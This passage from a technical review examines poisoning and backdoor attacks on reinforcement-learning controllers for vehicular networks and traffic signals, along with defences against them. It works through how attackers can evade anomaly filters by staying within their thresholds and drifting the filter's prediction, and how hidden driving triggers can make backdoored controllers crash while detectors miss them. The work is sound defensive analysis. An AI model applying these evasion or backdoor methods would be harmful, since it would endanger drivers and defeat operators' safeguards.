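In the Beijing test with 10% of vehicles attacked, the average detection rate hides a collapse in the last three rounds. Detection was 0.76 in round 1 and still 0.71 in round 7, then fell to 0.38, 0.14 and finally 0 in round 10. The rates match fractions of 21, which is about 10% of the city's 205 taxis, so the filter apparently missed all 21 false reports in the last round. That is a small sample, but a filter that normally caught 70% would almost never miss all 21 by chance. Talpur and Gurusamy say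 that average detection in Beijing doesn't fall below 69% even with half the vehicles attacked. This is true of that test, but the average was lower when fewer vehicles were attacked.

Accuracy, the share of all reports classified correctly, makes the filter look better than it is. If 10% of reports are false, accepting every report is 90% accurate. The filter averaged 92% in San Francisco and 85% in Beijing, so in Beijing it made more mistakes than accepting every report would have.

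### What passes the filter

For a defender, the most useful figure is the share of accepted reports that are false. In round 2 in San Francisco, with 10% of vehicles attacked, the filter caught 68% of false reports and wrongly rejected 4.6% of honest ones. If each of 500 vehicles sends one report, 50 are false and 450 are honest. The filter rejects 34 false reports and about 21 honest ones, so about 62% of its alarms are correct. It accepts 16 false reports and about 429 honest ones, so 3.6% of the reports that reach the agent are false.

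In general, if a share p of reports is false, the detection rate is d and the false positive rate is f, then the false share of accepted reports is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

| Test | False before filtering | Alarms that are correct | False after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, round 2 | 10% | 62% | 3.6% |
| San Francisco, round 1 | 50% | 93% | 26% |
| Beijing, round 1 | 10% | 61% | 2.7% |
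| Beijing, round 10 | 10% | 0% | 12% |

With half the vehicles attacked, the filter detected 66% of the false reports in San Francisco, and about a quarter of the reports it accepted were still false. In the last round in Beijing, it rejected 18% of the honest reports and none of the false ones, which increased the share of false reports in the data. A filter reduces that share only if its detection rate is higher than its false positive rate. An operator can't measure either rate on live traffic without knowing which reports are false, but it can insert its own test reports into a copy of the data.

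Alarms also become less reliable when attacks are rare. If 1% of reports were false and the San Francisco filter performed as it did in round 2, just 13% of its alarms would be correct. Revoking a vehicle's credentials after one alarm would therefore mostly punish honest drivers.

### An attacker who stays within the limit

Talpur and Gurusamy didn't test an attacker who deliberately stays within 10 of the filter's prediction, though some false reports may have passed because they happened to fall in that range. The false delays in the 2021 attack were between 3 and 9 ms. If the filter predicted 15 ms and the threshold was in milliseconds, those of 5 ms or more would pass.

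Even with a limit of 10 ms, an attacker needs few false reports to exceed Zhang and colleagues' safe threshold, which was 0.33 ms in the earlier placement example. If a share p of vehicles each change their report by 10 ms, the average changes by 10p ms, so the error stays below the threshold only while fewer than 3.3% of reports are false.

The real protection is better than that. Without a filter, the attacker in that example needed 41% of vehicles to report 6 ms instead of 24 before the agent stopped moving the service off the bad server. If the filter always predicts the true delay, the lowest report that passes is 14 ms. When a fraction p of vehicles send that report, the agent estimates a penalty of 240 − 100p for staying on the bad server and 174 − 10p for moving, so the attacker needs 73% of the vehicles. A working filter can therefore greatly increase the number of vehicles the attacker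 needs, even if it can't block the attack.

But GFCL's prediction comes from a window of recent reports, which an attacker can influence. For simplicity, suppose the prediction is just the average of recently accepted reports, and the attacker always reports 10 ms less than the prediction. Its first reports are 14 ms. These lower the average, which allows the next false reports to be lower still. The prediction m settles where

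m = 24(1 − p) + p(m − 10), or m = 24 − 10p/(1 − p)

If the attacker controls 42% of vehicles, the prediction reaches 17.3 ms by the time the window's contents have been replaced three times. It eventually settles at about 16.8 ms, and the false reports settle at about 6.8 ms. The table shows how the share of vehicles the attacker needs in the placement example depends on the way the filter makes its prediction.

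| Filter | False reports from the bad server only | False reports from both servers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Prediction always equals the true delay | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Prediction is the average of accepted reports | 0.42 | 0.27 |

When the filter's prediction follows the attacker's reports, the filter loses almost all its protection in one case and more than half in the other. A GRU might follow those reports faster or slower than an average would, so an operator should run this test on the real filter. Attackers who control a car's movement can also try to evade detectors. *Compromised ACC vehicles can degrade current mixed-autonomy traffic performance* (2021) describes cars with compromised adaptive cruise control that slow traffic without being detected.

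### What to do with rejected reports

Keeping rejected reports out of the window doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a server fails and its replacement is slower, so the true delay rises from 10 to 24 ms. Every honest report is now 14 ms from the prediction. A filter that learns only from accepted reports rejects them all, and its prediction never changes. A filter that learns from all reports soon adapts to the new server, but it also adapts to a large, sustained attack.

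GFCL's algorithm updates its training window with the values received in each time slot and has no step to remove the ones it rejects. The experiment probably didn't test how this affects the filter. In San Francisco, the false positive rate in a given round changes by only about two percentage points as the share of attacked vehicles rises from 10% to 50%. If false reports had entered the window, the predictions for honest vehicles would probably have changed more. Most likely, Talpur and Gurusamy trained the filter on clean data and introduced false reports only when they tested it.

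If the same was true in Beijing, honest changes in traffic or unstable training caused the collapse without any poisoning. The window moved only one slot per round, so the ten rounds covered very little of the drift that a controller faces in a day. The study doesn't explain the collapse. An operator who saw it in service would have to work out whether the traffic had changed, the training had failed or someone had poisoned the window.

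A sensible compromise is to set rejected reports aside and let them into the window only if independent evidence, such as the server's own log, supports the change they describe. Until then, the operator can use a prediction from an older window that it has checked. It may also need to stop the agent from learning, because the accepted reports no longer describe real conditions.

### The effect on the agent

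The 2022 study evaluated the filter without connecting it to a DRL agent, so it does not show how much the filter improves the agent's decisions. Fewer false reports should help, but a filter that rejects unusual honest reports can mislead an agent even without an attacker.

Suppose one server usually has a delay of 15 ms but takes 60 ms in one case out of ten, for an average of 19.5 ms. Another server always takes 18 ms, so it is better on average. If the filter predicts 15 ms for the first server and rejects any report more than 10 ms from that prediction, the agent receives only the 15 ms reports from the first server and chooses it over the second. A supervised model trained on the same filtered data would also underestimate the delay, but the agent would then send more vehicles to the first server, which might make its slow periods more frequent.

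Rejecting reports also leaves gaps in the agent's experience. If an operator deletes a whole record because its reward looks suspicious, the agent loses the state and next state too. These deletions are likely to cluster in unusual conditions, such as accidents and the end of a football match, when the agent has the least experience.

### Newer filters

A filter that learns can itself be attacked. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) examines how compromised vehicles can poison a shared anomaly detector or plant a backdoor in it, and develops defences against both. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) treats a related problem as a game between attacker and defender. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker leaves the labels correct, so checking labels alone won't detect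 the attack.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) addresses another problem, that reports from vehicles are often incomplete. It trains a DRL agent to detect misbehaviour from the data that does arrive, and rewards it based on whether each decision is correct. Training therefore requires labels showing which reports are false, and anyone who could corrupt those labels could poison the detector, which is also a reinforcement learner.

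A filter's effect on an agent has been tested for radio control, though not for vehicles. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* adds a filter to an agent that directs radio signals. The filter calculates a mean and standard deviation from the first ten rewards, which it assumes are clean. It then limits each new reward to between −2 and 2, and discards the whole record if the reward is more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean. Accepted rewards update the mean and standard deviation, so the filter can follow gradual change.

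The study tested the filter against reversed rewards. Without the filter, the agent learned a worse policy, and its average data rate was lower and less stable. This is better evidence than a detection rate because the operator cares about the data rate.

In one setting, shrinking good rewards did more damage than reversing them, but the study reports no test of the filter against shrunken rewards, which are harder to catch. For example, if honest rewards average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, a filter set at two standard deviations accepts anything from 0.4 to 1.6. It would accept a reward of 1 that an attacker had halved to 0.5, but reject one reversed to −1.

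The strictest setting, one standard deviation, gave the best results in the study. It could cause trouble over a longer period, because the filter recalculates its limits from the rewards it accepted. If honest rewards follow a normal distribution, those within one standard deviation of the mean have a standard deviation only 0.54 times the original. Repeated recalculation would keep narrowing the range, and the filter would reject more and more honest rewards even if nobody attacked. An operator using this kind of filter should set a minimum width for the accepted range and monitor how many rewards the filter discards on an ordinary day.

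## Training an agent to tolerate corrupted data

Every filter accepts some false reports, so an operator may also want a learning method that is less affected by them. Supervised learning has several such methods, and researchers have adapted most of them to agents. The experiments described below used video games, simple control tasks and artificial worlds with as few as four states. None used data from a vehicular network, so the traffic examples in this section only illustrate how the methods work.

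### Practising against false inputs

Adversarial training teaches a supervised model to cope with altered inputs. To protect the junction camera, an engineer would look for a small change to a picture of a bus that makes the model answer "lorry", and then train the model on the altered picture with the label "bus". In mathematical terms, the engineer chooses the model's weights θ to minimise the average of

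max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

where x is the picture, y is its correct label, δ is any change the attacker could make, and L is the penalty for a wrong answer.

A signal controller can practise in much the same way in a simulator. The engineer adds phantom cars to the reported queues but calculates the reward from the real queues, so the controller learns that a reported queue of 20 cars may contain only eight. This is a reasonable defence against run-time attacks if the practice attacks resemble what a real attacker could do. Demontis and colleagues list adversarial training among the main types of defence for DRL. They also note that researchers have tested DRL agents against only some of the known attacks on classifiers, so a controller that has practised against the published attacks may be unprepared for others.

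This kind of training doesn't protect the reward. A trained policy takes the state as input and never sees the reward, so this training can't teach it to tolerate a false one. During training, the reward serves as the label y, and adversarial training relies on y being correct. In the earlier placement example, staying on the bad server looks better than moving if half the vehicles there falsely report 6 ms. If the agent learns from those rewards while an engineer perturbs its inputs, it learns to stay there under a wider range of conditions. An operator can supply correct rewards in a simulator, but that helps only until the agent starts to learn from vehicles' reports.

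### Correcting rewards that are wrong at random

An operator who knows how often labels are wrong can compensate for the errors without finding them. A 2013 method for classifiers adjusts the penalty for each answer so that the effects of wrong labels cancel out on average. Wang, Liu and Li applied the idea to agents in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018). They noted that earlier work on robust reinforcement learning had mainly dealt with noisy observations, not noisy rewards.

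Suppose the reward has two possible values, r₊ and r₋. Let e₊ be the probability that a true r₊ arrives as r₋, and e₋ the probability that a true r₋ arrives as r₊. The agent replaces each reward it observes with a corrected one:

- [(1 − e₋) r₊ − e₊ r₋] / (1 − e₊ − e₋) if it observes r₊
- [(1 − e₊) r₋ − e₋ r₊] / (1 − e₊ − e₋) if it observes r₋

The average corrected reward equals the true reward. This matters more for an agent than for a classifier, because bootstrapping would carry an uncorrected bias into the values of other states. Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning with corrected rewards eventually learns the right values if the agent knows the error rates.

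For example, a city might have ten equally busy districts, each with a good server whose replies always reach the vehicle in time and a bad one whose replies never do. The reward is 1 for a reply that arrives in time and 0 otherwise. If 20% of reward reports are wrong at random, the agent replaces each reported 1 with 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 and each reported 0 with −0.2/0.6 = −0.33. The good server's average is then 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 and the bad server's is 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0, which match their true rewards.

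An attacker could instead reverse the same number of reports but take them all from two districts.

| Reports | Average corrected reward, good server | Average corrected reward, bad server | Server the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong at random in every district | 1 | 0 | Good |
| Targeted attack, eight honest districts | 1.33 | −0.33 | Good |
| Targeted attack, two attacked districts | −0.33 | 1.33 | Bad |

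In the attacked districts, the correction increases the error, raising the bad server's apparent advantage from 1 to 1.67. The formula assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true reward, but the attacker has made it depend on the district.

Estimating the error rates from the data doesn't solve this. Wang and colleagues use a majority vote among the rewards observed for each combination of state and action to choose the true reward, then count how many observations differ from it. In this example, all the reports about each server in a district agree, so the method would find no errors to correct. An attacker needs only a local majority of the reports to win the vote. Wang and colleagues acknowledge an earlier proof that an attacker can mislead any agent that makes no assumption about the form of the corruption.

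Even without an attacker, the vote is harder to use in traffic. It assumes that a given action in a given state always earns the same true reward, but real delays vary. It also needs the agent to visit the same state repeatedly, which rarely happens when the state contains many numbers. For Atari games, the team treated neighbouring frames as the same state. During an attack on a road, the data from neighbouring moments would probably all be false.

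An operator should also apply any correction before averaging the reports. If 41% of vehicles report 6 ms instead of 24 ms, every average is about 16.6 ms, and the log no longer contains the true value.

The correction makes rewards more variable, so the agent may need up to 1/(1 − e₊ − e₋)² times as much data. That is 2.8 times as much if 20% of rewards are wrong in each direction and 25 times if 40% are. At 50% the formula fails, because the reports then carry no information.

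With estimated error rates, the method raised PPO's combined score on five Atari games by about 80% at both 10% and 30% noise. The effect varied widely between games. At 30% noise, the score more than quadrupled in Carnival but fell by about a third in Seaquest.

*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2024) removed some of these restrictions. Its method divides the range of rewards into intervals and trains a neural network to predict how often the observed reward falls into each one, given the state, action and next state. It then moves the observed reward to the most likely interval. Because the network learns from similar situations, the agent doesn't have to return to exactly the same state. An ensemble of networks with different numbers of intervals also helps estimate the structure of the noise. The method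 scored best or within 5% of the best in 44 of 48 tests with this kind of noise, compared with 11 for the best existing method.

Chen and colleagues still assume that the noise is random and depends only on the true reward. If most of the reports about one server are false, the most likely interval is the false one. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies the two-value correction to agents that operate computers, where an automated judge is sometimes wrong about whether the agent has finished a task. That setting suits the method better than a Sybil attack does, because the judge's errors are not deliberate.

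### Voting between policies trained on separate data

Deep Partition Aggregation, a method for classifiers, requires no assumption about when the attacker lies. It divides the training examples into groups, trains a separate classifier on each group and combines their predictions by vote. Each example belongs to only one group, so one false example can change at most one vote.

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapted this to agents that learn from a log. It assigns whole trajectories (sequences of consecutive records) to groups, because the records within a trajectory depend on each other. A classifier's guarantee that one answer won't change isn't enough for an agent, because one different action can lead to different states and further mistakes. COPA therefore offers one guarantee about the action in each state and another about the total reward.

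In the simplest version of this defence, an attack of size K can change at most K policies. Each changed policy can move one vote from the winning action to the runner-up, so the winner is safe if it leads by more than 2K votes. Suppose 50 policies vote, with 35 for a green light on the main street and 15 for the side street. The lead is 20, so the result is safe up to K = 9. Adding or removing a trajectory adds one to K, but altering a trajectory adds two because the new version may belong to a different group. The decision can therefore withstand four altered trajectories.

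This protection is too small for the attack in the earlier threat model, where five vans send false reports during 40 of the 672 hours in a log. If each hour is a trajectory, even a unanimous vote among 50 policies can withstand only 12 altered hours. To withstand 40, the operator would need at least 161 policies, each trained on about four hours of traffic. If the operator assigned hours to groups by its own clock, an altered hour would stay in its group and 81 policies would be enough, but each would still train on only about eight hours.

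Traffic carries over from one trajectory to the next, whereas a game resets. A false report at 8:59 can leave a real queue at 9:00, so an hour of false reports may also alter the next hour's honest data, and an operator should include both hours when counting corrupted data.

COPA's guarantee about total reward is even harder to use on a road. To compute it, COPA searches every sequence of events that the attack could produce, and the search grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory. The method also requires an environment in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. Wu and colleagues tested COPA on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and on a driving environment called Highway. Highway is the closest any of these tests came to traffic, but the guarantee there still concerns logged trajectories, not messages from vehicles.

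Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the groups with differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise during training so that no small set of records has much influence on the result. If J is the expected total reward of a policy trained this way on clean data, the same training on poisoned data gives at least

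e^(−ε) (J − bδ)

where b is the largest possible total reward, and ε and δ measure how much the attack can change the probability of any training result. If δ is negligible, ε = 0.69 guarantees about half of J. A larger attack means a larger ε and a weaker guarantee. Unlike COPA's bound on total reward, this one also applies when the environment is random.

Liu and colleagues give separate guarantees for records altered after collection and for trajectories corrupted during collection. An intruder with a storage account can alter the records, while false vehicle reports corrupt the trajectories.

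In Freeway, the new method guaranteed a loss of no more than 50% with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. This probably exaggerates the improvement, because COPA's figure presumably comes from a larger dataset. The new method's Freeway dataset has 976 trajectories, and 0.008% of that is less than one. The guarantees about individual actions give a fairer comparison. With a similar score on clean data, the new method's actions could withstand 58.7 poisoned trajectories on average, and COPA's 10.1.

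The five vans corrupt 6% of the hours in the log, so a limit of 7.17% would cover them. But in Breakout the limit was only 2.05%, and an operator can't assume that a junction will behave like either game. A guarantee of half the normal performance may also be too weak to be useful. Even without an attack, the noise reduced one algorithm's score in Freeway from 20.1 to 16.6, and the strongest setting in Breakout reduced another's from 389 to 103.

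Both methods need a log that is already complete. Suppose instead that 50 policies vote on a live controller's actions and learn from the results. A false report changes one policy, whose vote decides a close contest. The controller now gives a different street the green light, and accurate reports of the resulting queues enter the training data of all 50 policies. The false report has therefore changed every policy's data, but the guarantee assumes that it changes the data of only one. The guarantee holds only as long as the winning action has a large enough lead in every state the controller encounters.

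An operator can partly avoid this by freezing the controller while it collects a log and then training a new controller offline on that log. The guarantee covers that round of training but not the next, because the first attack may have changed the controller that collects the second log.

Offline learning is less safe in some respects. Wu and colleagues cite a proof that, in a simplified setting, making offline learning robust to poisoning is strictly harder than making online learning robust. An offline agent also can't explore, and in the placement example exploration was the only way to correct a wrong estimate of which server was better.

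### Preparing for the worst plausible rewards

In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) consider an attacker that wants the agent to follow a target policy. They assume the attacker makes the smallest overall change to the rewards needed for this policy to outperform every alternative by a chosen margin. They set no limit on how large that change can be.

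A supervised version of their defence would list the sets of true labels that an attacker could have turned into the observed ones, and choose the classifier that does best in the worst case. Labels can be considered one at a time, but a defence for an agent has to account for how often each policy visits each state and takes each action, because the value of an action depends on the rewards in all the states that follow.

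For example, suppose a service can run on server A, B or C, with observed rewards of 5, 4.9 and 3. If an attacker wanted A to win by a margin of 0.1, it would have stopped changing the rewards once A led by 0.1. B is exactly 0.1 behind, which makes it suspicious, while C is further behind, so the attacker had no reason to change its reward. The smallest change that produces this result raises A and lowers B by the same amount, x. The true rewards are therefore 5 − x for A, 4.9 + x for B and 3 for C, for some unknown x of zero or more.

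| Policy | Observed reward | True reward if x = 0 | True reward if x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use A | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Always use B | 4.9 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Use A and B half the time each | 4.95 | 4.95 | 4.95 |

Always using A could do arbitrarily badly if x is large. Using A and B equally often gives 4.95 whatever x is, and no other policy does better in the worst case. For a sequence of decisions, the method finds the equivalent policy by solving an optimisation problem with linear constraints. Banihashem and colleagues proved that the resulting policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as it appears to earn under the poisoned ones.

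In their four-state example, the defence scored 0.03, compared with 0.34 for the best policy and apparently −0.42 for the attacker's policy. (The caption seems to swap the true and poisoned scores of the attacker's policy.) The defence also did much better than the attacker's policy in worlds with 9 and 18 states, as long as the defender assumed a large enough margin.

The choice of margin is the main weakness. If the attacker puts A ahead by 0.3 and the operator assumes a margin of at most 0.1, the defence treats A's lead as real and follows the attacker's policy exactly. Even without an attack, the defence may send half the traffic to B when B is truly 0.1 worse than A.

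The assumption that an attacker makes the smallest change that works also fits the five vans poorly, because they can send more false reports with almost no extra effort. Even if they did make the smallest change, the resulting near-tie would be hard to recognise in noisy traffic data. In the tests, random errors added after the attack weakened the defence because it could no longer identify all the suspicious alternatives. A wider tolerance helped, but it could also make the defence flag honest alternatives when there was no noise. The method also requires a table of states with known transition probabilities, and Banihashem and colleagues left its extension to neural networks for future work.

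Later defences include those of Nika and colleagues in 2023 and Bouhaddi and Adi in 2024, which Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe as robust training and detection schemes. An agent that is still learning has a harder problem than one with a complete set of poisoned rewards. It sees one reward at a time, so it has to estimate the gaps between actions while the attacker is still changing them. The attacker can also respond to the defence. Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attacks adjust to the agent's learning, and Banihashem and colleagues warn that an attacker might choose its margin based on the one it expects the defender to assume.

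### Limiting the loss to the amount of corruption

Corruption-robust learning allows an attack to do some harm but is designed to keep that harm proportional to the amount of corruption. Robust regression does this for supervised models by limiting how much the error can grow with the share of false labels. That share is a less useful measure for an agent, because a few false records can change which data it collects afterwards. Theorists therefore usually bound the agent's regret, the total reward it loses compared with following the best policy from the start.

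The bounds vary, but a simplified version for T days of learning is

regret ≤ a√T + bC

where C is the number of corrupted days, and a and b depend on the environment and the learning method. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning. Its daily average, a/√T, shrinks as the agent gains experience. If an attacker corrupts ten days in total, the extra loss is at most 10b, however long the controller runs. But if the vans send false reports every weekday, C is 5T/7. The bound on the average daily loss then never falls below 5b/7, even after years of learning.

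Liu and colleagues see little practical use for existing bounds of this kind. The proofs typically rely on strong simplifications, such as linear rewards and transitions. The bounds also measure loss against a perfect policy that nobody can compute in practice, so an operator can't convert them into minutes of delay.

Drift, meaning change that no attacker caused, weakens the bounds further. The simplified version assumes that the environment stays the same except for the corruption. If conditions also drift, the agent's data can differ from any fixed description of the road by the corruption plus the drift. If V is the total drift, measured in the same units as C, an agent that can't distinguish drift from corruption has a bound of a√T + b(C + V). Steady drift alone can therefore keep the bound on the average loss from shrinking to zero. Ordinary traffic can invalidate a guarantee that allows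 only for attacks, but a guarantee that also allows for drift may be too loose to be useful.

In the placement example, the safe threshold for false-reward error was 0.33 ms. If a server's true delay rises by 0.1 ms a day, it rises by 2.8 ms over a four-week log, more than eight times that threshold.

Forgetting old data reduces the effect of drift, but it can increase the attacker's share of the remaining data. For example, if the vans send false reports from 8 to 10 a.m. every weekday and the controller updates at 10 a.m., discarding older data can leave it with a higher proportion of false reports.

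| Data used for the update | Hours with false reports | Honest change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Last four weeks | 6% | 2.8 ms |
| Last 24 hours | 8% | 0.1 ms |
| Last four hours | 50% | 0.02 ms |
| Last two hours | 100% | 0.01 ms |

Here a memory of 24 hours greatly reduces the drift and barely increases the attacker's share, but it leaves the agent with very little experience of accidents, bad weather and other rare conditions. An attacker who knows when the controller updates could also concentrate its reports just before each update. The best length of memory depends on how quickly honest conditions change and how much of the day the attacker can be present. The operator can estimate the rate of change from its own equipment, but has to assume a figure for the attacker's presence.

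## Checking a trained policy for hidden triggers

A backdoor planted during training may have almost no effect on a controller's performance until its trigger appears, but it can still be dangerous. By contrast, the false states described earlier do harm without a trigger, so an operator may notice worse performance.

### How a policy learns a trigger

Let x be an ordinary state and f(x) the same state with the trigger added. The attacker wants a policy π_b that satisfies two conditions:

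π_b(a | x) ≈ π(a | x) and π_b(a | f(x)) ≈ π_target(a | f(x))

Here π is the policy that honest training would have produced, and π_target is the behaviour the attacker wants.

An attacker can plant a hidden trigger by altering rewards. Suppose the trigger for a traffic signal controller is three vans in a row at particular speeds, and the attacker adds 5 to the reward whenever the agent gives them a green light, so the agent learns to do so. If the trigger appears in 1% of training steps, the extra reward also raises the value of other states, by up to 0.01 × 5 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 0.45 with γ = 0.9. But the vans are about equally likely to appear whichever phase the agent chooses, so the value of every action rises by about the same amount and the agent's other decisions don't change.

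An attacker who can edit a log can also replace the recorded actions, and an agent trained to imitate the log will learn the replacements. A supplier, a contractor who labels data or a malicious participant in federated training could plant a backdoor. Someone on the road can create the trigger by driving, but also needs a way to falsify rewards or actions. Where rewards depend on delays reported by vehicles, the attacker's vehicles could in principle supply both the trigger and the false rewards.

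### Triggers that look like ordinary driving

In image recognition, a trigger is often a small coloured patch, which a person could spot, but a traffic trigger can be an ordinary combination of speeds and distances.

Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, planted backdoors in the DRL controller of a self-driving car designed to smooth traffic. They simulated 21 vehicles on a 230-metre ring road. When people drive all of them, small differences in speed grow into stop-and-go waves. The controller sets the car's acceleration from the speed and position of that car and the one ahead. It removed the waves in about 50 seconds.

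The team planted the backdoor by retraining the clean controller on 80,000 of its own decisions mixed with 800 false ones. The trigger is a narrow range of values for the two cars' speeds and the gap between them, which a driver in front can produce by slowing down. The team also tried a two-lane version.

| Attack | Own speed, speed ahead, gap | Backdoored controller | Clean controller |
|---|---|---|---|
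| Congestion, one lane | 3.99 m/s, 3.64 m/s, 13.45 m | Brakes at 2.1 m/s² | Accelerates at 0.18 m/s² |
| Crash, one lane | 3.99 m/s, 2.23 m/s, 2.17 m | Accelerates at 0.78 m/s² | Brakes at 2.98 m/s² |
| Crash, two lanes | 3.80 m/s, 1.81 m/s, 2.08 m | Accelerates at 0.09 m/s² | Brakes at 0.98 m/s² |

In the one-lane crash, the car closes the gap in about a second. In the two-lane crash, it would have hit the car ahead almost as soon without accelerating, so the backdoor only had to stop it from braking. A monitor that checks for extreme actions would detect nothing unusual.

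Ordinary performance tests would have missed the crash backdoor, because without the trigger the backdoored controller earned a total reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean one. When the trigger was present, the car crashed in all 20 runs from different starting conditions. Regularisation, which discourages large weights and so reduces overfitting, didn't prevent the attack.

Backdoors also work on traffic signal controllers. In *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2023) used a special way of driving as the trigger. Once an attacker activates the trigger, the controller considers only the waiting time of the attacker's vehicle. They report that the backdoor has a negligible effect on normal operation.

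More recent triggers involve several vehicles and last several seconds. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, attacked simulated driving agents that learn from logged data. They assume the attacker works for an outside data-labelling company. In 10% of the training trajectories, the attacker has its vehicles perform the trigger, changes the recorded action to a sudden left turn, and sets the reward to half the maximum final reward. The table gives results for the easiest of three maps, where a clean agent scored 388.

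| Trigger | Score without trigger | Score with trigger | Failed journeys with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars pass at the same time, one on each side | 368 | 8 | 100% |
| One car passes while another overtakes | 360 | 15 | 100% |
| One car brakes while another overtakes | 385 | 131 | 90% |

Without the trigger, none of the backdoored agents failed a journey on this map. On the harder maps, clean agents failed about a fifth of their journeys, so an occasional unexplained crash there would be weak evidence of a backdoor.

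A long enough test in realistic traffic could still set off such a trigger by accident. In recordings of American traffic from 2005 and 2006, two cars passing at the same time made up about 0.13% of passing manoeuvres. If manoeuvres are independent, a tester would need about 2,300 of them for a 95% chance of including a simultaneous pass. A tester who uses a simulator with few other cars might never see the trigger pattern, and an attacker could choose a much rarer one.

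Testers can also find a trigger by trying situations that nearly match it, but only if the attacker was less careful. In the first version of the attack, a single passing car was enough to make the agent turn left in every test. A later version added near misses with correct actions to the training data, and these false activations disappeared on the easiest map.

### Four checks from supervised learning

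The junction camera that tells buses from lorries shows how the usual checks work.

**Trigger search** looks for the smallest change that makes the model give one chosen answer to every picture. For a chosen answer t, it looks for the change δ that minimises

Σ L(f(x + δ), t) + λ‖δ‖

where the sum covers a set of clean pictures, L is the penalty for any answer other than t, and λ sets how strongly the search prefers small changes. If most answers require changes to a large part of the picture but "lorry" requires only a few pixels, those pixels may be a trigger.

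**Activation clustering** examines the training data. For each label, an engineer records the activations (the outputs of the network's last hidden layer) and divides them into two groups. The network may give the label "lorry" both to real lorries and to buses with a trigger patch, but based on different features, so their activations may fall into separate groups.

**Spectral signatures** look for the same separation along one direction. The engineer subtracts the average activation for the label, finds the direction v in which the examples vary most, and gives each example the score

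((h − h̄) · v)²

where h is its activation and h̄ is the average. Examples with the highest scores are the most suspicious.

**Pruning** removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, because the backdoor may rely on them. It doesn't require guessing what the trigger is. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that pruning makes the model perform worse on clean images.

### Why a controller doesn't fit these checks

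The ring-road controller's continuous actions don't form classes. An engineer can sort them into acceleration and braking, but an acceleration of 0.09 m/s² is normal among other accelerations, and it was wrong only because the car ahead was so close.

Trigger search has a further problem even with a short list of actions, because a few extra cars often should change a signal controller's decision. An image classifier, by contrast, shouldn't relabel a bus as a lorry because a few pixels change. If 14 cars are waiting on the main street and 13 on the side street, two more on the side street should change the decision. The search would find many small changes like this, all of which the controller handles correctly.

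If a trigger is spread over time, each moment may look harmless. Each of the driving agents from 2025 receives 259 numbers at each step, so a search for a ten-step trigger would have to cover 2,590 numbers. The search would also have to exclude physically impossible sequences, such as a car jumping between positions. Activation clustering and spectral signatures can examine sequences instead of single states, but whoever runs them must choose the sequence length.

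Harm can also come much later than the trigger. In the ring-road congestion attack, the car braked at 155 seconds and the waves returned around 180 seconds. The four checks each examine the model's immediate response, and braking at 2.1 m/s² is not in itself a mistake. An operator has to run the simulation long enough to see the congestion, then work out which earlier action caused it.

The lack of a labelled clean set affects every check. Nobody can confirm from a log that 0.18 m/s² was the right acceleration. A trusted simulator can supply clean states, though it might leave out rare situations. If an engineer prunes every neuron that is inactive on ordinary weekdays, the controller may lose its response to traffic leaving a stadium. Activation clustering and spectral signatures also need the poisoned training data, which a city that buys a finished policy won't have.

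### The defences tried on vehicles

Wang and colleagues ran two of the four checks, spectral signatures and activation clustering. They considered methods such as trigger search too closely tied to images. They gave the two checks all 800 trigger examples alongside the genuine data, more than a real defender could expect to have, but both failed.

The spectral signature scores of the trigger examples fell within the range of the genuine ones. For activation clustering, the silhouette score, which is close to 1 if the data forms two clearly separate groups, was 0.75 for the poisoned data and 0.74 for the genuine data. Genuine driving data therefore already forms two distinct groups, so finding two groups is weak evidence of poisoning.

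The team chose triggers close to genuine data, so these results don't show that the checks would miss a less careful attacker's triggers. Their conclusion that state-of-the-art defences are unsuitable for such attacks is also rather broad, since they tested only two.

Chen and colleagues tried two defences that act during training. The first smooths each logged action by combining it with its neighbours, which weakens sudden actions. Failures caused by sudden braking fell from 100% to between 21% and 31%, depending on the map, but failures caused by the left turn stayed at 100%. Smoothing also weakens genuine emergency stops in the log, so it might teach the agent to brake too gently in a real emergency.

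The second defence limits the size of each training update and adds noise, a form of the differential privacy described earlier. The agent still failed every journey. Chen and colleagues suggest that the limit had little effect because the poisoned records didn't produce unusually large updates.

The study didn't run any defence designed for reinforcement learning. It judged such defences inapplicable because they were built for fixed patches. Xuan Chen is the first author of both the study and BIRD, one of those defences, so this judgement deserves some weight, but the study did not test it.

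### Defences that look for lost reward

*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to check a trained policy without knowledge of the attack or access to the training process. An operator needs the policy and a clean environment to run it in. BIRD tries to reconstruct the trigger, then fine-tunes the policy to remove the backdoor. SHINE (2024) also combines reconstruction with fine-tuning.

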